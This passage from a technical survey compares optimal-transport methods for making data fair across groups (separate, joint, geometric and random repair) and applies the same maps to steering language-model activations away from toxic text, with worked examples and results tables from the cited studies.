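Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which does not guarantee that the features together are independent of group. For example, two test scores could each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among both women and men, but a correlation of +0.9 among women and −0.9 among men. Separate repair would change nothing, because each score already has the same distribution in both groups. Yet someone who guesses "woman" whenever both scores are on the same side of average would be right 86 per cent of the time. A firm that accepts everyone above average on both tests would take 43 per cent of the women and 7 per cent of the men. LEACE would not help either, because the groups' means are equal.

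Johndrow and Lum ran a simulation that showed a similar flaw. In 10,000 artificial records, the second feature depended on the first more strongly in one group than in the other. After each feature was repaired separately, predictions for the group with the stronger dependence still had a much longer tail of high values.

Their remedy is to repair the features in a chain. They repair the first feature as usual. For the second, they rank each person among people in the same group with the same repaired first feature, and they repeat this for each later feature, matching people on all the features already repaired. In the example with two tests, the first score stays as it is, and the second becomes a measure of how well someone did given their group and their first score. The repaired scores are then jointly independent of sex, if the analyst estimated all these conditional distributions correctly.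 On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, this method made predictions of rearrest nearly identical across races, with slightly lower accuracy.

The other option is to move all features together to their joint barycentre. For the two tests, with equal weights, that is a bell curve in which the scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.85. This move requires half the average squared movement of the chain. The map multiplies each woman's average across the two tests by 0.61 and the difference between her two scores by 2.7.

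Joint repair doesn't preserve people's rank on each feature, which was part of the simple version's appeal. A woman who scored 1 on both tests ends up with 0.61 on both, while another who scored 0.9 and 0.5 ends up with 0.97 and −0.11. The second woman was behind on both tests and is now ahead on the first. An employer could reasonably ask for the reason, which involves the correlation between the two tests among men.

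Joint barycentres are also harder to compute. With two groups, the task is no harder than finding the optimal map from one group to the other, according to del Barrio and colleagues, because the barycentre lies part of the way along that map. This shortcut doesn't work with more groups. Some methods shift a finite set of points until they form the barycentre, and must be rerun to produce new points. Others train neural networks that can keep producing new points. Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, trained one network to move the groups to the barycentre for any choice of weights, and tested it on four uses, including fairness. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes repairing the outcomes together with the features, whereas Feldman and colleagues' method leaves past outcomes unchanged.

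### Groups of different sizes

An optimal transport map moves each point to exactly one place. Such a map exists if the starting distribution has a density, but a real data set is a finite list of people, and the groups may differ in size. Del Barrio and colleagues illustrate this with groups of 4 and 7. Each member of the smaller group has a weight of 1/4 and each member of the larger group a weight of 1/7, so the optimal plan has to split individuals' weights. The first member of the smaller group sends a weight of 1/7 to the first member of the larger group and the remaining 3/28 to the second.

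One could still give each person a single new position by averaging the positions the plan assigns to them. But then the small group occupies 4 points and the large group 7 different ones. The two sets are close but not identical, so a flexible enough classifier can tell them apart.

The alternative is to split each person into weighted copies, one for each pairing in the plan that includes them. Each of the 10 pairings in this example produces one copy for the small group and one for the large group, at the same position and with the same weight, so the repaired groups match exactly. The data set grows from 11 records to 20. Splitting suits training data, but it is awkward when a firm has to decide about an applicant whose copies may fall on both sides of the cut-off.

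Del Barrio and colleagues compared these options on Adult Income, a data set used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used five numerical features, including age, education and weekly working hours, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained the classifiers on 27,325 unrepaired records, then repaired only the 2,500 test records. Because the classifiers could not adapt to the repair, this experiment is closer to editing a network's activations than most fairness experiments are. The ratio in the table is the share of women predicted to be high earners divided by the same share for men.

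| Repair of the test records | Logistic regression, error | Ratio | Random forest, error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Jointly, one new position each | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Jointly, with split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The ratio in the last row is exactly 1 because the researchers fitted the repair to the same 2,500 people on whom they measured it. The two groups therefore sat on the same points, and no classifier could have treated them differently, but the ratio may not be exactly 1 for new records. The other ratios have margins of error of about 0.1, so these results do not show that joint repair without splitting is any fairer than separate repair. Correlations between features evidently matter less in this data set than in the example with two tests.

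Splitting barely raised the logistic regression's error, but it raised the random forest's by 3.7 percentage points, eliminating most of the forest's advantage. This is probably because the forest had learned finer details of the original data, which the repair disturbed.

### What full repair costs when the classifier retrains

Feldman and colleagues measured the cost in the more usual setting, where the classifier trains on repaired data. They used two public data sets:

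- **Adult Income**, with 48,842 people and gender as the protected attribute.
- **German Credit**, with 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks and age as the protected attribute. They divided the people at age 25, where earlier researchers had found the most potential for discrimination.

They removed the protected attributes and any feature without a natural order, then repaired each remaining feature separately. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that here separates the two outcomes with a straight boundary. *Utility* is 1 minus the balanced error rate for predicting the recorded outcome, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

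Before repair, the classifier's decisions failed the 80 per cent rule on both data sets. Full repair lowered utility only slightly on Adult Income, from about 74 to 72 per cent, but on German Credit it lowered utility from about 72 to 50 per cent, leaving the classifier useless.

Feldman and colleagues suspect that the data explains the difference, because the other fairness methods they compared also lost accuracy on German Credit. They may be right, but it is odd that accuracy fell all the way to chance. Repair preserves everyone's rank within their age group, and a young applicant with more savings than other young applicants is presumably still a better risk. The predictions should become worthless only if age explained nearly everything. The small size of the data set may also be a cause, because there cannot be more buckets than people in the smaller age group. A single data set of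 1,000 people is weak evidence of how much repair usually reduces accuracy.

The researchers also repaired Adult Income for gender and race together, treating each combination, such as white women or non-white men, as a separate group. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the two losses from repairing for gender or race alone. They attribute this partly to the size of the data set, which left enough people in every subgroup.

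At every level of fairness, some version of the repaired data gave higher accuracy than three earlier fairness methods. Part of that lead did not come from the repair, because logistic regression on unrepaired data was already fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression in the earlier work. The researchers suggest this may be because they set their classifiers to give both outcomes equal weight.

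All these figures count a prediction as correct if it matches the recorded outcome. When the records reflect discrimination, a classifier that stops discriminating will appear less accurate. Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may then be the desired result. Income and credit records give no way to separate this effect from a real loss of information.

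## Moving groups only part of the way

Full repair can reduce accuracy by more than an organisation will accept, as it did on the German Credit data, and the 80 per cent rule does not require identical acceptance rates. Feldman and colleagues therefore let the user choose an amount of repair, λ, between 0 (leave the data alone) and 1 (full repair). Data can be half repaired in several ways, and some hide group membership much better than others.

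### Three kinds of partial repair

*Combinatorial repair* moves a value part of the way in rank. Suppose that the top tenth of scores begins at 300, 420, 500, 640 and 700 in five different groups. Full repair replaces all five values with the median, 500. Combinatorial repair moves each value along the ordered list:

new position = (1 − λ) × old position + λ × median position, rounded down

With λ = 1/2, the group in position 1 moves to position 2 and receives 420. If there are only two groups, the list has no values between theirs, so Feldman and colleagues instead moved values along a list of all the feature's valid values in their experiments.

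*Geometric repair* moves a value part of the way in size:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

The lowest of the five groups would now receive 400. In the admissions example, full repair gives 625 to both a woman with 750 and a man with 500. Half repair gives her 687.5 and him 562.5. Feldman and colleagues prove that each group's distribution moves exactly a fraction λ of the way to the shared distribution.

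*Random repair* comes from del Barrio and colleagues. It draws a lot for each person:

repaired record = fully repaired record with probability λ, original record otherwise

With λ = 1/2, the woman with 750 has an even chance of dropping to 625 or keeping her score.

Only geometric repair always preserves rank within a group. Combinatorial repair can reverse two people's order because their group's place among the groups may change from one rank to the next. Random repair can also reverse their order, for example by leaving one woman's score at 700 while lowering another's from 750 to 625. Feldman and colleagues could only conjecture that combinatorial repair becomes fairer as λ rises, but in their experiments it gave about the same fairness and accuracy as geometric repair.

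### Closer groups can still be easy to tell apart

Geometric repair reduces the Wasserstein distance between the groups, but how well anyone can guess a person's group depends on the total variation distance. Del Barrio and colleagues show with a simple example how much these two distances can differ.

One group's values are spread evenly between K and K + 1, and the other's between −K − 1 and −K. With equal weights, the barycentre is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. Geometric repair slides both groups towards it without changing their width, which is 1. The centres start 2K + 1 apart and end up (1 − λ)(2K + 1) apart. As long as this gap is at least 1, the groups do not overlap and a single cut-off separates them perfectly. Once it is smaller, the total variation distance equals the gap, so in general

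total variation distance = min(1, (1 − λ)(2K + 1))

The table gives the case K = 2. The balanced error rates are those of the best possible guess of the group.

| λ | Gap between centres, geometric repair | Balanced error, geometric repair | Balanced error, random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

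Geometric repair achieves nothing against the best guess until λ passes 0.8. For K = 50 it achieves nothing until λ passes 0.99.

Random repair does better here because del Barrio and colleagues show that it leaves a total variation distance of at most 1 − λ between the groups, whatever their original distributions. The distance is exactly 1 − λ times its value before repair, since the fully repaired people have the same distribution in both groups and only the people left unrepaired contribute to the difference.

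Groups that do not overlap at all are an extreme case. In the admissions example, the total variation distance starts at 0.71. Geometric half repair reduces it to 0.40 and random half repair to 0.35, which is little reason to prefer random repair. The difference grows when many weak proxies add up. With the 400 independent proxies described earlier, the best guess of someone's sex is right 98 per cent of the time. Geometric half repair lowers this to 84 per cent and random half repair to 74 per cent.

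Neither geometric nor random repair guarantees much at moderate strength. If a firm accepts 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group, the 80 per cent rule is certain to hold, whatever classifier the firm uses, only if the total variation distance is below 0.1. For the admissions scores, this requires a λ of about 0.88 with geometric repair and 0.86 with random repair.

A user can also limit detection directly instead of choosing λ. *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021) looks for the repair that changes the data least while keeping the total variation distance between the groups below a chosen limit. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) defines partial repair by a set of tolerances, with zero meaning full repair, and uses these tolerances to bound the total variation distance.

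### The cost of drawing lots

Random repair treats people with the same score differently by chance. For example, two women who both scored 750 can end up with repaired scores of 750 and 625. If the pass mark is 700, only one passes, and the firm could give the other no reason except the random draw.

The protection is also uneven. In the example with K = 2, random repair at λ = 0.8 leaves one record in five unchanged, and anyone who sees one of those records knows the person's group for certain. The bound describes the population as a whole, so it doesn't protect those individuals.

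Using one draw for a person's whole record also matters. If the firm drew separately for each feature, someone with ten such features would have only an 11 per cent chance of having them all repaired at λ = 0.8, and a single unrepaired one would reveal the person's group.

If a classifier is not retrained after partial repair, its expected error is a weighted average of its errors on the original and the fully repaired data, with weights 1 − λ and λ. On the Adult Income data, del Barrio and colleagues recorded how much repair was needed before the confidence interval for the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates reached 0.8.

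| Classifier | Repair | λ needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.30 | 20.7% |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% |
| Random forest | Random | 0.50 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.50 | 20.8% |

Random repair did better overall, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, an interval can reach 0.8 while the ratio is still below 0.8. Second, random repair used the method that splits records into weighted copies, which also had the lowest errors under full repair, so some of random repair's advantage may come from the splitting. For the random forest at higher values of λ, geometric repair gave the higher ratio.

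### Fairness at every decision threshold

Geometric repair has a better case when the thing to repair is a model's score. Many classifiers first give each person a score between 0 and 1, and the organisation then accepts everyone above a threshold, which it may later change. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, want the scores to be fair wherever the threshold ends up. They measure unfairness by

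U = average over all thresholds τ of |γ_A(τ) − γ_B(τ)|

where γ is a rate for group A or B, such as the share of people accepted at threshold τ. *Distributional parity* means that U is zero. The rate can also be the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people accepted, or the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people accepted.

For acceptance rates, U equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, calculated from the distance each score moves instead of its square. If we plot the share of each group that scores below each value, the area between the two curves is U when summed over thresholds and the Wasserstein distance when summed over ranks.

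This implies their theorem that geometric repair multiplies U by 1 − λ and changes the scores, on average, by λ times as much as full repair would. The repair also never widens the gap in acceptance rates at any threshold, because at each rank the two groups' repaired scores lie between their original ones.

This does not remove del Barrio and colleagues' objection, since the average gap can be small while the gap at one threshold is large. When their K = 2 example is rescaled to scores between 0 and 1, repair at λ = 0.8 reduces U from 0.83 to 0.17. Yet a firm with its threshold at 0.5 still accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Random repair of the same scores would reduce both U and the gap at every threshold by that same factor, with the same average change in scores. Geometric repair has the advantage that it involves no lottery and keeps everyone in order.

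Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also claim that no other adjustment can reduce unfairness further without changing scores more on average. That seems to hold only for groups of equal size. If one group is 70 per cent of the population, moving both groups to the barycentre changes scores by an average of 0.42 times the original Wasserstein distance between them. Moving only the smaller group to the larger group's distribution makes the groups just as alike, but changes scores by an average of only 0.30 times that distance.

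Their result for true and false positive rates is more useful. For these rates, U need not fall steadily as λ rises, but they prove that it is a convex function of λ, so any local minimum is also the global minimum and a simple search finds the best value. U is convex because the gap between the groups at each rank changes linearly with λ, and an average of absolute values of linear functions is convex.

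They tested this on two versions of the Adult Income task, using logistic regression for race and a support vector machine for sex. The full repair in the table is an earlier method that makes the score distributions identical. Each cell gives U, followed by the gap at the worst threshold.

| Protected attribute and rate | No repair | Full repair | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, true positives | 0.219 / 0.430 | 0.028 / 0.129 | 0.025 / 0.068 |
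| Race, both kinds of error | 0.142 / 0.299 | 0.049 / 0.094 | 0.021 / 0.055 |
| Sex, true positives | 0.065 / 0.114 | 0.052 / 0.104 | 0.014 / 0.042 |
| Sex, both kinds of error | 0.035 / 0.077 | 0.047 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.079 |

The best λ for race was about 0.73 for true positives and 0.75 for both kinds of error. Partial repair can therefore be fairer than full repair, as well as more accurate. Full repair equalises acceptance rates between groups across all their members, which can overcorrect when the aim is to treat qualified people alike. In the last row, however, full repair made the results less fair, and even the best λ hardly helped.

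Accuracy fell only slightly. The chance that the model scores a random high earner above a random low earner, a common measure of accuracy, fell from 0.834 to 0.816 for race and from 0.884 to 0.882 for sex.

### What half-strength steering leaves behind

Steering a neural network also involves choosing a strength. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, use the formula for geometric repair:

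new activation = (1 − λ) × activation + λ × transported activation

The most common kind of steering adds a multiple of the difference between two mean activations, for example those of civil and toxic text. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) points out that adding the whole difference is an optimal transport map if both sets of activations are Gaussian with equal covariances. Under those conditions, adding half the difference is geometric repair at λ = 1/2, except that only the toxic activations move.

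*HyperTransport* (2026), which steers image generators, describes intermediate values of λ as progressively closing the gap between the two distributions. This is true when the gap is measured by Wasserstein distance, but the example from del Barrio and colleagues implies that a half-strength edit can halve that distance and leave the concept fully readable. This is an inference from their formula, as they did not study neural networks.

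This may matter in practice because activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Small differences between toxic and civil text can add up across them, as weak proxies do, and the two sets may start far apart. If their means differ initially, any λ below 1 also fails to achieve linear guardedness, because a fraction 1 − λ of the difference remains.

A concept can be readable in a model's activations without the model acting on it. Suppose that along some direction toxic text lies between −3 and −2 and civil text between 2 and 3. A probe trained on these activations puts its cut-off at 0. Steering at λ = 0.6 moves the toxic text up by 3, to between 0 and 1. The old probe now classifies all of it as civil, but a new probe with a cut-off at 1.5 still identifies every toxic case. The model's later layers resemble the old probe because their weights are fixed, so the model might stop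 writing abuse even though a new probe can still read the concept perfectly.

The effect on behaviour need not be proportional to the strength of the edit either. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified language model and tested eleven real ones, with concepts such as joy and depression. As strength increased, how often the concept appeared in the output mostly followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply and levelling off. Half the strength can therefore have almost none of the effect or nearly all of it. For small edits, the damage to the model's general predictions grew roughly with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the damage to about a quarter.

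The strength that works best for changing behaviour may not make the distributions match. Rodríguez and colleagues had their best results against toxicity at λ = 1, but *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its own method works better at strengths above 1, which move activations past the target.

For model internals, random repair would mean applying the full edit to a randomly chosen fraction λ of responses. That might be tolerable when the aim is to narrow an average gap between groups of applicants, but when the edit targets abusive text, it would leave a fraction 1 − λ of responses unedited.

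## Applying the same maps to a neural network's activations

Fairness researchers chose optimal transport so that repair would change people's records as little as possible. Singh and colleagues apply the same idea to a neural network, looking for the smallest edit that makes its activations on toxic text resemble those on civil text. Which edit is smallest depends on how close the resemblance has to be.

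### Matching the means

Their edits are *affine*: they multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector. They apply only to toxic activations, and civil ones stay as they are. Suppose first that the edited toxic activations need only have the same mean as the civil ones, which by the theorem behind LEACE is enough to defeat linear probes. The edit with the smallest average squared change is then

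edited x = x + (μ_civil − μ_toxic)

where μ stands for a mean. Every toxic activation moves by the same vector, the difference between the two means. Engineers were already using this *steering vector*, but without a proof that it was the best choice.

Matching the means fixes the average move. The average squared length of the moves equals the squared length of the average move plus the variance of the moves, so it is smallest when the variance is zero, which happens only if all the moves are identical. The proof doesn't assume that the edit is affine, so no other edit of the toxic activations could match the means with less movement.

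Suppose that along one direction, toxic activations have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, while civil ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The edit subtracts 4 from the toxic activations, which makes the means equal but leaves the toxic activations twice as spread out. A nonlinear probe can use that difference to tell the groups apart.

### Matching the covariances as well

Singh and colleagues' other edit also matches the covariances, meaning the spread in each direction and the correlations between directions:

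edited x = μ_civil + A (x − μ_toxic)

A = T^(−1/2) (T^(1/2) C T^(1/2))^(1/2) T^(−1/2)

T and C are the covariance matrices of the toxic and civil activations, and the power 1/2 means a matrix square root. In one dimension, A is the civil standard deviation divided by the toxic one. In the example it is 1/2, so 6 becomes 1 and 2 becomes −1. The average squared change rises from 16 to 17. Multiplying by −1/2 would also give the right spread, but it would reverse the order of the activations, and the average squared change would be 25.

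This edit is the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions with the groups' means and covariances. The size of an affine edit depends only on means and covariances, so the smallest edit would be the same if the activations were Gaussian. For Gaussians, matching means and covariances matches the whole distributions, and the smallest edit that does this is the optimal transport map, which is affine. If the activations aren't Gaussian, the edit is still the smallest affine one that matches the means and covariances, but the groups can differ in other ways.

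For a single feature, this is also the repair that Feldman and colleagues apply to normally distributed test scores, except that they move both groups to a shared distribution between the two. If they instead moved the women onto the men's distribution and left the men alone, the woman with 750 would receive 500, the score of the man at the same rank.

### Why steer instead of erasing

Singh and colleagues think erasure suits gender better than toxicity, because a model that cannot recognise toxic text might produce more of it. In the one-dimensional example, if half the text is toxic, LEACE gives every activation the value 2. This moves civil text halfway to the toxic mean, and later layers that respond to this number may treat civil text as partly toxic.

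Matching the means, like erasure, prevents a linear probe from telling edited toxic activations from civil ones. The two methods differ in where the activations end up. Steering makes the later layers process everything as civil text, while erasure makes them process everything as something between civil and toxic. A steered model could still be worse at tasks such as moderating comments, which require it to recognise abuse. Singh and colleagues compare their edits with several other methods of reducing toxicity but not with LEACE, so the argument that this difference could make erasure increase toxicity is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

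### Early results with biographies and toxic text

Their experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019. One experiment used the biographies labelled with gender and profession. The researchers moved the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's, then trained a new profession classifier. The gap in the table is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between men's and women's recognition rates.

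| Edit | BERT: gap | Accuracy | GPT-2: gap | Accuracy | Llama2-7b: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Means | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Means and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Matching the means did about as well as LEACE, which makes sense because both equalise the means and little else. Matching the covariances reduced the gap further on all three models and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

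The covariance edit also addressed Gonen and Goldberg's complaint that words still clustered by gender after older debiasing methods were applied. Singh and colleagues prove that after the edit, two activations from the same gender are on average no closer together than two from different genders. The proof concerns the average over all pairs, so small clusters could survive. In a sample of 1,000 biographies, however, about 52 per cent of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is roughly what chance would produce.

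For toxicity, they used the large version of GPT-2 and edited its last layer at each generation step where the activation was closer to the toxic mean than to the civil one. They sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, scored them with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, and averaged the highest score from each prompt. This average, called *expected maximum toxicity*, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 when they matched only the means and to 0.29 when they also matched the covariances. *Perplexity*, a rough measure of poor fluency that is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with means alone and to 30.7 with both.

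Other methods did better at the time. DExperts, which combines the model with separately trained expert and anti-expert models, reached 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2, but the affine edits needed no further model training. Singh and colleagues suspect the edits fell short partly because they fitted them on the last token of complete sentences but used them at every step.

### Moving one unit at a time

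The covariance formula becomes impractical for larger models. Each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 *units*, the numbers that make up an activation, so its covariance matrix has more than five million entries. The formula also requires the toxic covariance matrix to have an inverse, but a matrix estimated from only a few hundred example sentences can't have one.

Rodríguez and colleagues therefore edit each unit separately, in a method they call activation transport, or AcT. For a single unit, the optimal map is Feldman and colleagues' formula for repairing a test score, with civil text as the target: each toxic value becomes the civil value of the same rank. Storing full distributions for every unit would take too much memory, however, so they replace the curve with a straight line:

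1. Run a few hundred toxic and civil sentences through the model and average each unit's values over the tokens of each sentence.
2. Sort the toxic values and the civil values, and pair them by rank.
3. Fit the line, new value = ω × old value + β, that best predicts the civil value from the toxic one.
4. Keep this edit in place while fitting the next layer.

If the toxic values are 2, 4 and 6 and the civil values are −1, 0 and 1, then ω is 1/2 and β is −2. The paper's printed formula for ω divides by the spread of the civil values, apparently by mistake. That formula would make ω equal 2 here, widening the distribution instead of narrowing it. The fitted line adds no computing time because engineers can merge it into the model's existing linear layers.

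Many earlier steering methods are special cases of this map. Setting ω to 1 gives the steering vector, setting it to 0 fixes a unit at a constant value, and setting β to 0 with ω below 1 shrinks the unit's activity. Rodríguez and colleagues expected the fitted slope to help because toxic and civil activations in Gemma have visibly different spreads. To test this, they had the models continue 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language and used a separate classifier to flag toxic continuations. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences.

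| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| | Shift only | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| | Shift and slope | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| | Shift only | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| | Shift and slope | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Adding the slope had no detectable effect on toxicity in these measurements, and it made Gemma's output somewhat less fluent. It helped slightly when the edit was meant to make answers more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemma chose the right answer 21.1 per cent of the time without an edit, 25.1 per cent with shifts alone and 26.0 per cent with both shifts and slopes.

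The best evidence for the transport theory comes from a test in which Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma write about chosen topics. The full linear map had the most effect at a strength of about 1, which is full transport, as the theory predicts. With shifts alone, the effect peaked at about 2.5.

Matching more than the means seems worthwhile in the biography experiment but not in the toxicity experiments, perhaps because of what uses the activations afterwards. In the biography experiment, a new classifier trained on the edited data and could use any remaining difference in covariance. Gemma's later layers have fixed weights, so removing differences that don't affect their output gains nothing. GPT-2 does not quite fit this explanation, since covariance matching reduced its toxicity further, though with a higher perplexity.

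AcT also differs from fairness repair in how it applies its map, which the formula does not show. Feldman and colleagues use a different map for each group, whereas AcT applies the same line to both toxic and civil text. In the one-dimensional example, toxic activations move to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which were the civil activations' original values, but the civil activations also move, to mean −2 and standard deviation 1/2. A retrained probe could separate the two groups as easily as before, because a line with a positive slope only shifts and rescales the values. AcT leaves values outside the range of its toxic examples unchanged, which complicates this slightly, but it is still not a repair in Feldman and colleagues' sense, because it can change how later layers respond without hiding the concept.

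Fitting units separately also leaves their correlations unmatched, as repairing test scores one at a time does.

### Training all the layers together

AcT fits each layer with the earlier edits in place, but does not account for how an edit will affect later layers. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) make this criticism of layer-by-layer steering in general in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They propose approximating each layer with a linear function to predict these effects.

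Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, take a more direct approach. Their method, which gave the paper its later title, *LinEAS*, keeps one line per unit but trains all the lines at once. Training minimises

sum over layers and units of W(edited toxic values, original civil values)² + γ × penalty

where W is the Wasserstein distance, which for a single unit requires only sorting. The penalty grows as the lines depart from leaving values unchanged, so a larger γ confines the edit to fewer units.

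The researchers gave each method only 32 toxic and 32 civil sentences. As a demanding comparison, they also fine-tuned each model by reinforcement learning, using the same toxicity classifier for the reward and the later scoring. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Model | No edit | AcT | LinEAS | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
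| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.30 |

LinEAS clearly beat AcT on Gemma. On the other models, the differences were small or close to the variation between runs. Fine-tuning did better than LinEAS on the two larger models, and on all four with a harder set of prompts. LinEAS raised perplexity by less than 0.7 and lowered MMLU by less than a point. It took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for AcT and 5,940 for fine-tuning.

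Even the gain on Gemma may not come entirely from joint training. The researchers placed each method's edits where that method worked best overall, so AcT and LinEAS were applied to different parts of the network. The earlier AcT experiments, which used hundreds of sentences and placed the edits after Gemma's normalisation steps, reduced toxicity to 0.56 per cent. Joint training may matter most when examples are scarce.

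LinEAS can also work when it edits very few units. On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues raised γ until LinEAS edited only about 1 per cent of units. Toxicity was about the same as when it edited all units, and perplexity and MMLU were a little better.

Ordinary steering vectors, which add the full difference in means at every layer, raised Gemma's perplexity from 14.8 to 23.5 and lowered its MMLU score from 53.0 to 26.9, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The shift-only version of AcT uses the same kind of vector without such damage. The difference is probably because the ordinary vectors were computed from the unedited network. A shift at one layer persists into the next, where the ordinary method adds the full difference again. AcT measures the difference that remains after the earlier edits and adds only that.

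### Separate moves for different kinds of toxic text

A single shift treats toxicity as one thing. Toxic comments include threats, insults and obscenity, and Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, suggest that activations for different forms of a concept may lie in different places and need different moves. Their method, CHaRS, has three steps:

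1. Group the toxic activations into clusters, and do the same with the civil ones.
2. Compute a transport plan between the clusters, where P_ij is the share of all activations that the plan sends from toxic cluster i to civil cluster j. A smoothing term spreads each cluster over several destinations.
3. Move each activation by a weighted average of the shifts between clusters, with more weight on the toxic clusters nearest to it.

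In symbols, if a_i and b_j are the centres of the toxic and civil clusters, then

edited x = x + Σ w_ij(x) (b_j − a_i)

w_ij(x) = P_ij k(x, a_i) / Σ P_pq k(x, a_p)

Both sums run over all pairs of clusters, and k becomes smaller as x gets further from the centre. With one cluster on each side, this is the ordinary steering vector. As in del Barrio and colleagues' example with groups of different sizes, averaging the destinations doesn't make the distributions match exactly.

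Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with AcT, using the same kinds of measurement as the earlier AcT experiments. Each cell shows the results with no edit, with AcT, and with CHaRS.

| Model | Toxic continuations, % | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.93 / 0.67 / 0.53 | 14.40 / 14.62 / 15.06 | 53.0 / 51.8 / 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80 / 1.93 / 1.23 | 9.17 / 9.32 / 9.85 | 65.5 / 64.6 / 64.5 |
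| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 / 1.80 / 1.03 | 10.13 / 10.36 / 10.61 | 74.3 / 73.7 / 73.4 |

The CHaRS paper concludes that CHaRS reduces toxicity further without additional harm to the model's general abilities. But on all three models, CHaRS had slightly higher perplexity and a slightly lower MMLU score than AcT. Steering more strongly with a single vector might have produced the same pattern, and the toxicity comparison did not include a plain difference in means.

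### Whether clusters add anything to a single vector

*One Vector or Many?* (October 2026) makes that comparison. It first proves that the average of the clusters' shifts, weighted by cluster size, equals the ordinary steering vector for any transport plan.

For example, suppose half the toxic activations are insults centred at 4 and half are threats centred at 8, while the civil activations form equal clusters at 0 and 2. The means are 6 and 1, so the steering vector is −5. A plan that keeps the clusters in order moves insults by −4 and threats by −6. A plan that reverses the order moves insults by −2 and threats by −8. A plan that splits each toxic cluster evenly between the two civil clusters moves insults by −3 and threats by −7 on average. The overall average is −5 in each case, because every plan moves the whole toxic distribution onto the whole civil distribution.

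CHaRS can therefore differ from a steering vector only where an activation's weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the default settings in the CHaRS code for toxicity, the weights hardly differ from the cluster sizes, because the code clusters averages of whole texts but edits single tokens. The four cluster centres lie close together and far from any one token, so every token is nearly the same distance from all of them. Across three layers of Gemma-2-2B and of IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, the average push differed from the steering vector by at most 2.7 per cent.

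The generated text was equally similar. The study compared the CHaRS code at every layer with the shift-only version of AcT, on both models and at two strengths. The methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, defined as agreement within 10 per cent on toxicity and 2 per cent on perplexity. The study did not reproduce the advantage over AcT that Abdullaev and colleagues had reported for Gemma. It did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where they had reported larger gains.

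The study also includes a version that does treat tokens differently. It groups individual tokens into 32 clusters and shifts each token mainly according to the nearest clusters. The table shows how much less toxicity this *selective map* left than a steering vector of the same strength, with one layer edited. A strength of 1 adds the full difference in means once.

| Strength | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
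|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% less (not significant) | 6% less (not significant) |
| 2 | 16% less | 29% less |
| 3 | 39% less | 61% less |

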